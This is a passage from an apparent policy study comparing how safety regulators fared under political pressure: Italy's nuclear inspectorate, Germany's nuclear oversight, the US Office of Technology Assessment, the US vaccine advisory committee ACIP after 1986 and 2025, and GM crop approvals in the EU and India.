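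Several fields, including chemistry and civil engineering, each depended on a single expert. The nuclear department would have to judge where to bury waste, but it had no specialist in geology or groundwater and had to borrow one from another part of ISPRA. It also had no systematic way of learning from incidents elsewhere, a weakness that had hurt the American NRC before Three Mile Island. The reviewers praised the staff's commitment and their standards for dismantling plants, but called the resources "clearly insufficient" in several areas.

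The abolition can't explain all of the staff shortage. Many of the people about to retire must have started work when Italy still had a nuclear industry, and the state had recruited few successors since. ISIN, the inspectorate that eventually replaced ISPRA's department, described its staffing gap as "historic" (ISIN, 2023). Still, the 2009 law had allowed for up to 100 staff, and even 50 would have been a clear improvement on 35. The years after 2011 were also the last good chance for older specialists to train younger ones before retiring.

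The March 2014 decree created the permanent replacement, the National Inspectorate for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ISIN), with up to 60 technical staff and, again, no new public money. The government had 90 days to appoint ISIN's director but took more than two and a half years. ISIN began work in August 2018, so the temporary arrangement of December 2011 lasted more than six and a half years.

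EU law was probably the main reason Italy got a permanent regulator at all, since no Italian party or industry was pressing for one nearly as hard as the EU. The 2014 decree implemented a European directive on managing spent fuel and radioactive waste, which required member states to have a competent regulator for them whether or not they still ran nuclear power plants.

### A regulator for the third attempt

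Italy is now preparing to return to nuclear power. On 23 September 2026, the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that lets the government write new nuclear rules by decree within twelve months. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) notes that the law itself does not authorise any plants or choose any sites. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare* reports that the environment minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised on 23 November to submit drafts of all the decrees within 10 to 15 days.

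The inspectorate is larger than its predecessor but still understaffed. In its July report to parliament, ISIN (2026) counted 79 staff for the 90 posts that the law allows, and five of the 79 were working for other public bodies. It called this barely enough for its present duties, even without new reactors. The foreign reviewers had already said that it needed more staff. *Dove finiscono i rifiuti radioattivi italiani?* (Vitetta, 2026) reports that the inspectorate again complained of insufficient resources at a parliamentary hearing in October. Italy now has 34,600 cubic metres of radioactive waste in 62 temporary stores. It still has no national repository because none of the places that experts found suitable has agreed to host one.

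Under both the 2009 law and the 2014 decree, operators were supposed to pay for the regulator's services. In 2026 ISIN was still waiting for ministers to approve a schedule of charges, so it continued to depend on the state budget.

The enabling law also calls for an independent nuclear safety authority, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*. ISIN has asked the government to strengthen it and give it that role. The 2014 decree gave ISIN duties over closed plants, research reactors and waste, so ISIN or another body will need wider legal powers before Italy can license a power station. Nuclitalia, a company set up by three large Italian firms to prepare new reactors, told senators in July that a control authority would do more than anything else to move the programme forward, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Dl nucleare*.

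American utilities wanted a credible regulator in 1974 for much the same reason. In Italy, however, politicians' interest in the regulator has risen and fallen with their plans for reactors, even though the country had nuclear waste the whole time. An authority founded mainly to get new plants approved could be as easy to close as the last one if voters changed their minds a third time.

### Why Germany kept its inspectors

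Germany's parliament voted to phase out nuclear power in the same month as Italy's referendum, and Germany then added a federal regulator. A 2013 law restarted the search for a permanent waste repository, and the next year the government opened an office to regulate that search. The office, now called the Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management, later took over the licensing of interim storage sites and nuclear transport from the radiation protection office. The state ministries continued to supervise the nuclear plants.

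Some of those ministries probably need fewer reactor specialists than they did in 2011, so the total number of inspectors could have fallen even as the list of tasks grew. The government has also worried about this, and in 2020 it adopted a strategy to maintain the country's nuclear expertise after the last shutdown, including by training young specialists. But no German government used the decision to close the reactors as a reason to abolish the bodies that supervised them.

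German law charges nuclear plant owners for the cost of supervising them, which made inspectors easier to keep because abolishing their jobs would save taxpayers little. Italy's new agency had no income of its own, so a finance minister looking for savings had more reason to cut it. In 2017 the German owners also paid about €24 billion into a public fund for storing and disposing of their waste.

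The two countries also differed in other ways. Germany had 17 reactors in early 2011 and took twelve years to close them all, and the plants still running needed a regulator. Italy had produced no nuclear power for more than two decades. Unlike Italy, Germany was also not rushing to cut public spending. The comparison therefore can't show whether the fees, the slow phase-out or the healthier budget did most to protect Germany's inspectors.

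### Advice for Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for the US Congress from 1974 to 1995. As an advisory body, it had no plant owners to charge, so it depended entirely on money that Congress voted each year. It could not inspect a factory or forbid a product, and many of its reports dealt more with cost or usefulness than with danger. This section includes it because it was a safety institution in the broadest sense and Congress closed it without a successor ready.

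Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, when enthusiasm for technology had faded and voters were worried about smog, pesticides and nuclear plants. In 1971 Congress had stopped funding a supersonic airliner after a long fight over its noise, cost and possible damage to the atmosphere. During that fight the Nixon administration had withheld a critical report by its own scientific advisers, and some members of Congress concluded that they needed experts who did not work for the president. Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, had argued since the 1960s for "technology assessment", which meant studying a technology's side effects before they became hard to undo. He became the office's first director.

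Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on the OTA's board. Committee chairs asked for studies, and the board decided which to approve. A team then worked on each study for a year or two with an advisory panel of companies, academics and campaigners with opposing interests. The panel criticised the drafts but did not have to agree with the result. The finished report set out several options and their likely effects, and left the choice to Congress.

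Reports of this kind could still influence the law. In 1983 OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. By the mid-1990s OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself. It produced about 750 studies in all.

### Neutrality as a strategy

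The standard account of the office is *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), by the political scientist Bruce Bimber. He argues that whether experts who work close to politicians take sides depends on whom they work for, whereas many scholars had assumed that such experts always do eventually. A president's advisers have one employer, who can reward loyalty and ignore unwelcome advice. OTA worked for hundreds of members of Congress, from both parties and dozens of rival committees, and a report that pleased one group could lose it the support of another. It therefore had a practical reason to adopt what Bimber calls a strategy of neutrality, whatever its staff privately thought.

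In the 1970s Republicans complained that Senator Edward Kennedy, a powerful member of the office's board, was using the office for his own purposes. John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, tied its work more closely to the congressional committees and took care to serve both parties. The complaints became rarer, which supports Bimber's view that an institution's design can discourage partisanship.

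In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA stood by it after outside experts reviewed it. Some conservatives regarded the office as hostile from then on. But one unwelcome conclusion is weak evidence of bias, and no administration since has come close to building such a defence.

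Critics had a better case on speed and duplication. A report that took two years sometimes arrived after the vote it was meant to inform. Congress could also get research from the Congressional Research Service, audits from the General Accounting Office (GAO) and scientific advice from the National Academies, though these bodies seldom did the same work as the Office of Technology Assessment. The research service mostly summarised what others had written, and the GAO at that time mainly examined how agencies ran their programmes.

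### The 1995 vote

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, after a campaign that drew on public anger at Washington. They had promised to shrink the government, and their leaders wanted to start with Congress so that nobody could accuse them of sparing it. OTA was the smallest of the four agencies that served Congress and the easiest to close. The other three survived, although the GAO lost about a quarter of its staff.

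Some Republicans supported OTA. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired its board, led the effort to save it, and in June 1995 the House voted to keep some of its funding. The Senate did not agree, and the final spending bill funded only its closure. OTA shut on 29 September 1995.

Bimber attributes the closure more to budget politics and the value of a symbolic cut than to any failure of neutrality. That fits the evidence better than the charge of bias, because a Republican led the office's defence, which would have been unlikely if it were widely seen as a Democratic mouthpiece. Neutrality may still have made the office easier to close. Many members of Congress thought well of it, but its reports rarely gave any of them a decisive argument, so few would risk much to keep it. No industry needed its approval to sell anything, and most voters had never heard of it.

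Public unease about technology helped to create the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but hostility to technology played almost no part in its abolition in 1995. By then the anger was directed at government and the people who worked for it, which made a body of government experts a natural place to cut. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, was enthusiastic about computers and space travel, and thought members could ask scientists for advice directly.

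Congress defunded OTA but never abolished it. The 1972 act is still law, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it in a spending bill. Rush Holt, a physicist who represented New Jersey in the House until 2015, repeatedly proposed doing so. In 2019 House Democrats put $6 million for the office into a spending bill, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

Congress has instead rebuilt part of the work elsewhere. It asked the GAO for a trial technology assessment, published in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. In 2019 the GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office, set up a permanent science and technology team. Supporters of reviving OTA object that an auditor's habits don't suit open-ended questions about the future. But the team is better protected than OTA was. Its head reports to the Comptroller General, who serves a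 fifteen-year term, and a Congress that tried to abolish the team would come into conflict with the agency that audits the federal government.

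## Vaccine safety in the United States: reform in 1986, replacement of the advisers in 2025

Campaigns by American parents who distrusted vaccines have twice changed the federal bodies that oversee vaccine safety. In 1986 one campaign helped win compulsory injury reporting and a compensation fund. In 2025 a leader of a later campaign became health secretary and dismissed every member of the government's main vaccine advisory committee.

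### Who does what

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to license a vaccine for sale after reviewing the trials and the factory. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then recommends who should have the vaccine and when, relying on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts founded in 1964. ACIP's work groups study the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the CDC's director adopts, changes or rejects the result. States decide which vaccines children need to attend school.

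ACIP only advises, but replacing its members can change what families pay for vaccines, because under several laws its recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers and the government pay for. Once the director adopts a recommendation, private insurers must cover the vaccine at no charge to the patient, and the federal Vaccines for Children programme buys vaccines for poorer children from a list that the committee draws up.

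The FDA and CDC jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports of possible injuries from anyone. A report shows only that a health problem occurred after a vaccination. To find out whether the vaccine caused it, CDC researchers can use the medical records of millions of patients in the Vaccine Safety Datalink to compare people who had the vaccine with people who did not. Both systems date from 1990, and VAERS was a direct result of the 1986 reform.

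### Whooping cough and the lawsuits

In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary about severely disabled children whose parents blamed the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. Parents who contacted the station founded a group called Dissatisfied Parents Together (DPT).

They had a real grievance, because the whooping-cough part of the vaccine contained whole killed bacteria and often caused fever. A study in Los Angeles had found about one convulsion for every 1,750 doses. It was much less clear whether the vaccine also caused permanent brain damage. Doctors feared the publicity would do more harm than the vaccine, because a similar scare in Britain in the 1970s had cut vaccination from about 80 per cent of children to about 30 per cent, and large epidemics had followed.

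Lawsuits then threatened the supply. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine suits against makers of the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the CDC advised doctors to postpone older children's doses to leave enough for babies.

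### What the 1986 Act did

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in October 1986. Its best-known part is the compensation programme, in which a family brings its claim against the health secretary, not the manufacturer, and specialist judges in a federal court decide it. If a child suffers an injury listed in the law within the time limit set for it, the court presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. For any other injury the family has to prove the cause, but it never has to prove that anybody was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, which have come to more than $5 billion.

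Families had to use this court first, but they could refuse its award and sue the manufacturer. The Act protected companies from claims over unavoidable side effects if they had made the vaccine properly and given adequate warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court interpreted this protection as ruling out claims that a company should have designed a safer vaccine.

The Act also required doctors to record the manufacturer and batch number of every dose, to report listed injuries to the government, and to give parents written information about risks. These requirements helped the government detect a problem in 1999, when VAERS reports suggested that a new vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection, was causing bowel obstructions in babies. The CDC suspended use of the vaccine within months, further studies confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

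Congress sent the scientific dispute to the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the government. In 1991 the institute's reviewers found evidence consistent with a rare, acute brain reaction to the whooping-cough vaccine, but not enough to say whether the vaccine caused permanent damage. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues found evidence of another explanation for some cases. Of 14 patients whose brain disease doctors had blamed on the vaccine, 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy.

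The Act also required the health secretary to promote safer vaccines. In 1996, the FDA licensed a purified whooping-cough vaccine for babies that causes fewer fevers and convulsions than the older vaccine, but its protection fades sooner. Japan had introduced such vaccines in 1981, so American doctors might have adopted one even without the Act.

### Why everybody signed

Each party needed something it could not easily get alone. Parents wanted records, warnings, safer vaccines and money for their children's care, and many had little hope of winning in an ordinary court. Paediatricians wanted a reliable supply and fewer lawsuits. Manufacturers wanted stronger protection than they got, but the compensation programme would still spare them most claims. The bill also let drug companies export some medicines that the FDA had not yet approved, which gave the industry another reason to support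 it.

President Reagan's Justice Department opposed the compensation programme, and Reagan said he signed the bill with mixed feelings. Congress did not pass the tax to fund the programme until the following year.

The Act strengthened monitoring and gave the parents who had campaigned for it influence, but not control. At least two of the nine voting members on the commission that advises the secretary on compensation must represent injured children. Other seats are held by doctors and lawyers, including a lawyer who represents manufacturers. When the health department narrowed the table of injuries in 1995, partly because of the scientific reviews, the parents' group could object but not stop the change. Its founders came to feel that the government had broken its side of the bargain, and the group, by then called the National Vaccine Information Center, became a leading opponent of vaccine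 mandates.

### From campaign to cabinet

The later movement was based on a different claim, that vaccines cause autism. Large studies in several countries have found no link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an environmental lawyer, took up the cause in 2005 and later led Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns and sues over vaccines. The movement gained many new supporters during the Covid-19 pandemic, because vaccine mandates angered people who had never worried about childhood shots.

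Kennedy ran for president in 2023 and 2024, then withdrew and endorsed Donald Trump, who made him health secretary. The movement needed one ally with enough voters to be offered a cabinet post, and a bare majority of the Senate to confirm him, but it did not have to persuade Congress to change any vaccine law. Kennedy won over hesitant senators partly by promising not to alter ACIP, according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

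The laws that tie money to ACIP's recommendations set no rules for who sits on the committee. The secretary chooses its members without Senate confirmation. On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17. He named new members two days later and added more in September, January and February. The secretary's dismissal of the members politicised the committee and took one announcement, whereas the parents of the 1980s had spent four years negotiating a law.

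The CDC's director could still reject the committee's advice. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez, a scientist, as director in July, and the White House dismissed her in August, less than a month into the job. She told a Senate committee in September that Kennedy had ordered her to dismiss vaccine officials without cause and to promise to approve every ACIP recommendation, which Kennedy denied. Several of the CDC's most senior scientists resigned in protest at her removal. The FDA's vaccine chief, Peter Marks, had already left under pressure in March.

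### The new committee's work

The replacement committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it recommended that people decide individually about Covid vaccines and advised against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). The advice against the combined vaccine had some scientific basis, because the combined shot causes more fever convulsions in toddlers than separate shots do, and the CDC already preferred separate shots for the first dose.

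The December decision on hepatitis B was harder to defend. The committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the vaccine for all newborns, leaving the choice to parents if the mother had tested negative. Kevin Ault, a former member, told CIDRAP that the committee had focused on a single study and passed over dozens of others.

In January 2026 Jim O'Neill, then the CDC's acting director, made a much larger change, cutting the number of vaccines routinely recommended for all children from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked the department to bring the American schedule closer to those of other rich countries, and O'Neill cited discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. Several such countries do recommend fewer vaccines, so it was reasonable to study the comparison. But the department bypassed ACIP, even though the secretary had by then chosen all its members.

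The movement was not solely responsible, since Trump also played a part. Job cuts across the federal government also had other motives. In March 2025 the department announced that it would cut about 2,400 CDC jobs as part of a general reduction, which would have weakened the agency whatever the secretary thought of vaccines.

### A committee that cannot meet

The American Academy of Pediatrics, which had helped negotiate the 1986 law, sued with other medical groups. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, in Boston, suspended the January schedule, the committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments. Federal law requires advisory committees to have balanced membership, and Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken that law by choosing people who were "distinctly unqualified". He also held that Congress had given ACIP a role in setting the schedule, so the CDC could not change it alone.

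The government had argued that courts could not review such decisions. When Murphy asked its lawyer whether a judge could intervene if the CDC held lunches to help people catch measles, the lawyer said no. The exchange appears in the order, which the government's lawyers attached to their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026). If the government's view had prevailed, the public would have had no legal protection against a secretary who ignored the evidence.

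The order protected the old schedule but left ACIP with too few members to vote. Murphy had anticipated this. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy's changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules* quotes Murphy's question, "how can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" The FDA continued to license vaccines, including a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. But the CDC's vaccine recommendations had stopped, Stobbe (2026) reported in September in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*.

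Both sides deserve some blame for the paralysis. Woodward and Zorn argued that the judge should have suspended only enough appointments to restore balance. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron also complained, at the appeal hearing on 6 October, that the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The government said it could not just name new members because the court might block them as well. But Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* reports that the medical groups accused the department of stalling the appeal for months. The department also did not appeal against the parts of the order that restored the schedule and suspended the votes. In November it was still taking nominations for new members, with a deadline of 31 December.

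Meanwhile the administration kept trying to change the childhood vaccine schedule. On 29 May Trump signed an order telling the CDC to follow an assessment that recommended fewer vaccines, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. In June Kennedy gave ACIP a new charter that shifted more of its attention to ways of preventing disease besides vaccination. The department said this clarified the committee's role, but critics pointed out that the old charter had required members to have expertise in vaccines.

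On 10 August a second presidential order asked for fewer vaccines and for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) explained that an executive order could not change the childhood vaccine schedule by itself. The July 2025 version was still in force, and it already included Kennedy's decision to stop routinely recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children. The CDC's new director, Erica Schwartz, had told senators that vaccines were safe and effective, but would not commit to opposing Kennedy or the president if she disagreed with them.

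### Monitoring and compensation

Kennedy has made some changes that the parents of the 1980s might have welcomed. In August 2025 he revived a task force on safer childhood vaccines, which the 1986 Act had created and the government had disbanded in 1998. He has also called the compensation programme slow and unfair to families. That complaint has some merit, since many cases take years and the $250,000 limit on payments for pain and suffering has never risen with inflation.

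His other decisions suggest that he already had an answer in mind. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2025 that the department had hired David Geier, who had long promoted the theory that vaccines cause autism, to analyse federal data on that question. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to describe the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim". Kennedy told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change.

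Control over the schedule also gives the secretary influence over the compensation and legal protections established in 1986. A vaccine qualifies for the compensation programme only if the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women and Congress taxes it. Removing that recommendation could therefore put families' compensation and doctors' legal protection in doubt. Murphy found that changes to the schedule affected liability, but did not decide how much.

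### Did the old committee have it coming?

Kennedy said he dismissed the members mainly because they had conflicts of interest and the public had stopped trusting them. The first charge had been a serious one in 2000, when a congressional investigation found that several committee members who voted for the rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing such vaccines. In 2009 the health department's inspector general reported that 97 per cent of the disclosure forms from the CDC's outside advisers in 2007 had at least one omission. However, that figure covered all the agency's advisory committees, and an incomplete form does not prove a conflict.

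In August 2025, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict of interest at meetings had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Most of the recent conflicts involved research funding, and fewer than 1 per cent of members had personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees or shares. Members declare their own interests, so the study could have missed some conflicts. But Kennedy did not show that any of the 17 had hidden one, and stricter disclosure would have been a more obvious remedy than dismissing them all.

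At least two of the advisers Kennedy appointed, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had a different kind of conflict of interest, because they had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. ACIP withdrew its recommendation for the rotavirus vaccine in 1999, and in 2016 it advised against a nasal flu vaccine that had stopped working well. Kennedy was wrong when he wrote that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine, even one later withdrawn for safety reasons.

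### Trust and vaccination rates

He was right that trust had fallen, but replacing the committee has not restored it. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of adults who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63 per cent in September 2023 to 47 per cent in January 2026. Each poll surveyed a national sample of more than a thousand people online and by telephone, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Trust fell sharply among Democrats and hardly changed among Republicans. The polls can't separate the effect of the dismissals from that of the publicity around them, but they give no sign that the new advisers regained the trust of people who had lost faith in their predecessors.

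Vaccination rates had been falling for years. In the 2024–25 school year, 92.5 per cent of kindergarten children had received both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, down from 95.2 per cent five years earlier. The CDC compiles these figures from reports by state health departments, most of which collect records from nearly all their schools. Those children entered school before the new committee was appointed in June 2025, so it cannot have caused their missing doses.

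In a KFF and *Washington Post* survey of a representative sample of 2,716 parents in July and August 2025, about one in six said they had delayed or skipped at least one childhood vaccine other than those for flu and Covid. Most of those decisions must have come before the dismissals. Measles cases reached a 35-year high in 2026, according to the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, but the decline in vaccination that allowed the disease to spread began well before Kennedy took office.

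### Substitutes for ACIP

Medical societies and states have replaced the lost advice with their own. CIDRAP's Vaccine Integrity Project reviews the evidence and publishes its search methods so that others can check its conclusions. The American Academy of Pediatrics issued its own childhood schedule in August 2025. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed one alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of north-eastern states formed another. The main association of health insurers promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering the vaccines that were recommended on 1 September 2025.

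The government put pressure on the substitutes. On the day the academy published its schedule, Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned that doctors who departed from the official list would lose their legal protection. He was right that the academy accepts donations from vaccine manufacturers. The department later ended nearly $12 million in grants to the academy. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Barred From Ending Pediatric Group’s Funding for Now* (2026) reported that a federal judge temporarily blocked the cut in January 2026, finding that it was probably retaliation for the academy's speech.

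These bodies can advise doctors, but they cannot add a vaccine to the Vaccines for Children list or require insurers to pay. Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called them "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). They also leave families in different states with different official advice.

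### Two outcomes from one field

| Part of oversight capacity | After the 1986 Act | In 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Independent scientists reviewed disputed injuries | All 17 ACIP members and several senior CDC scientists left |
| Access to information | Doctors had to record batches and report listed injuries | Reporting systems remained; medical societies lost their places in ACIP's work groups |
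| Power to act | FDA licensing unchanged; new duty to promote safer vaccines | FDA licensing continued; ACIP could not vote after March 2026 |
| Freedom to publish | Parents received written warnings; reviewers published their findings | The secretary ordered a change to the CDC's position on autism |
| Independence | Courts decided compensation; parents held a minority of advisory seats | The secretary chose every adviser, and the White House dismissed a director who resisted him |

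The 1986 Act mainly improved access to information and removed little. The later changes did the most damage to expertise and independence. Much of the monitoring system survived, so it may still detect new injuries, but the CDC has fewer independent people to interpret them and no working committee to change its advice.

The campaigners' aims explain part of the difference. The parents of the 1980s also believed that a vaccine had harmed their children, but they accepted a law that sent the question to outside scientists, who might disagree with them. Kennedy says he also wants better evidence, and the revived task force supports that claim. But he ordered a new official position on autism before his department had finished its research, so he seems to want a different conclusion more than better evidence.

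How each side gained power probably mattered more. The parents needed votes from both parties to pass a law, because Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate. They also needed doctors and manufacturers, who had a supply crisis to solve, to at least tolerate the law. Even a campaign to ban vaccines would have had to bargain. Kennedy could replace the committee without the agreement of doctors or companies, who had nothing to gain from it. Congress had made ACIP's advice legally important without fixing its members' terms or the grounds for dismissing them, so any future secretary, including one who supports vaccines, could replace the whole committee again.

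## Regulators whose findings were set aside: genetically modified crops in Europe and India

Kennedy dismissed the vaccine advisers he distrusted, but governments that opposed genetically modified (GM) crops rarely went that far. In Europe and India, they let the expert bodies keep their staff and duties but refused to allow crops that those bodies had found safe. Most of the disputed crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars.

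### Europe's halt and its new food agency

The EU approved MON 810, a Bt maize from the American company Monsanto, in 1998. By then Europeans had good reason to doubt official promises about food. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe despite an epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease". In March 1996 they admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. GM soya began arriving in European ports the same year. In June 1999 five governments announced they would block new GM approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

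The EU never formally declared a halt to approvals, and it denied that one existed when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. The WTO panel concluded that a halt had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had contributed to undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute (WTO, 2006). The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

In 2002, largely because of BSE, the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to separate the scientists who assessed risks from the officials responsible for farming and trade. The Americans had split the AEC for a similar reason. But the NRC, the nuclear regulator created by that split, could refuse a licence, whereas EFSA can only publish an opinion. The European Commission and national governments decide what to do about that opinion, so they can easily bypass EFSA.

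### From an opinion to a vote

Corteva, a seed company, applied through the Dutch authorities in January 2023 to sell a GM maize called DP51291 for food and animal feed. EFSA adopted its opinion in October 2024. The Commission then drafted an approval, and national representatives voted on it in June 2025 and again, in an appeal committee, in July. A draft passes or fails only by a qualified majority, at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Neither vote produced one, so the decision went back to the Commission, which approved the maize in September. These dates come from the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP51291* (2025), a resolution objecting to the approval. If a crop is to be grown in Europe, a national authority also assesses the risks, according to a chart in the European Commission's *GMOs* (2016).

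EU governments usually deadlock over GM crops but rarely over other subjects. According to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), governments had not reached a qualified majority on any GM approval since the current law came into force in 2003. In 2012, only 82 of 1,946 votes in the EU's standing committees, on all subjects, ended without a qualified majority. The Commission found that governments objected mostly for reasons other than science.

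EFSA's opinion still largely determines whether GM crops can be imported, because the Commission follows it when governments can't agree. The Commission approved four more GM crops for import this way in December 2025 (Castaldi, 2025, *EU Commission Authorises and Renews Four GE Crops for Import*). Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of it GM, so a refusal would be expensive.

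Crops for European fields have fared worse. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 EU governments opposed a Bt maize called 1507, which EFSA had assessed favourably, and five supported it. Larger states had more votes, and the opponents fell short of a qualified majority. The Commission could have approved the maize but never did, although it wrote in its 2015 review that the law forbade it to leave applications undecided indefinitely. *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (Guerrero, 2025) reports that MON 810 is still the only GM crop that EU farmers may grow.

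### National bans and the 2015 opt-out

EU law used to let a government ban an approved crop only if it had scientific evidence of a serious risk. Nine countries banned MON 810 under that rule. EFSA examined such bans and found that the evidence did not justify them, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. The governments bypassed EFSA by keeping their bans anyway, and in March 2009 environment ministers voted down a Commission proposal to make Austria and Hungary lift theirs.

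A 2015 directive also let governments ban a crop for reasons that EFSA does not assess, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Nineteen states used it against MON 810 before the deadline that October, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Seventeen excluded their whole territory, Belgium excluded only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom excluded Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Monsanto had 30 days to object to each request and objected to none. Little changed on farms, because none of the five countries where farmers grew the maize opted out.

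The directive made it easier for governments to refuse GM crops, but it probably helped EFSA, because a government that disliked the crops no longer had to pretend that EFSA had got the science wrong.

### The chief scientific adviser

Commission president José Manuel Barroso created the post of chief scientific adviser at Britain's suggestion. Anne Glover, a Scottish microbiologist, took the post in January 2012 and said publicly that GM food was no riskier than other food. In July 2014 nine campaign groups, including Greenpeace, asked Barroso's successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, to scrap it. Their letter, *The position of Chief Scientific Advisor to the President of the European* (Muilerman, Then and colleagues, 2014), argued that the post gave one person too much influence and that nobody could find out what advice she gave. It also called her statements on GM crops one-sided. Corporate Europe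 Observatory's *EFSA's director thinks Juncker does not need a Chief Scientific Adviser* (2014) adds that one adviser with private access to the president could have been used to bypass EFSA.

The post ended with Barroso's term that autumn, and many scientists blamed the campaign. Fondation Sciences Citoyennes, which had signed the letter, later said its appeal was one of the reasons the post ended. The Commission told The Pharmaceutical Journal (2014) that the post had lapsed automatically because Barroso had created it for his own term. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Juncker chose not to renew it.

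Glover's own account makes the campaign look less important. She told Paquay (2015), in *I strongly support NGOs' call for more transparency*, that she had informed Juncker in September that she would not seek to stay on. Before leaving, she had also complained that many people in the Commission did not want a scientific adviser, according to The Independent's *Researchers attack Brussels for ousting top scientific adviser Professor Anne Glover*. Juncker had been prime minister of Luxembourg, one of the five countries behind the 1999 halt. The letter probably made it easier for him to drop a post he and his officials did not much want.

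A year later the Commission appointed a group of seven scientific advisers. The group's formal opinions are public, whereas much of Glover's advice to Barroso was confidential. Glover had said she strongly supported the campaigners' call for openness. The group's advice was no more favourable to the campaigners than hers had been. In 2018 it advised the Commission to revise the GM law because the law no longer suited newer methods of plant breeding.

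### India's moratorium

India's Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, in the environment ministry, had the legal power to approve GM crops. On 14 October 2009 it concluded that farmers could safely grow Bt brinjal, an aubergine that resists a common caterpillar. Indian farmers already grew Bt cotton, but Bt brinjal would have been the country's first GM food crop. The committee considered the decision too important to make alone, so it sent its recommendation to the government.

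The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, published the expert report behind the recommendation, wrote to state governments and attended public meetings in seven cities, which drew almost 8,000 people. On 9 February 2010 he imposed a moratorium. In his decision, reprinted in Outlook India's *A Moratorium On The Release Of Bt-Brinjal*, he noted that every state that wrote to him had urged caution or opposed the crop, and that the developers had carried out the safety tests themselves. Monsanto owned 26 per cent of the main developer, Mahyco. Pushpa Bhargava, a biologist whom the Supreme Court had placed on the committee, said that eight essential tests were missing.

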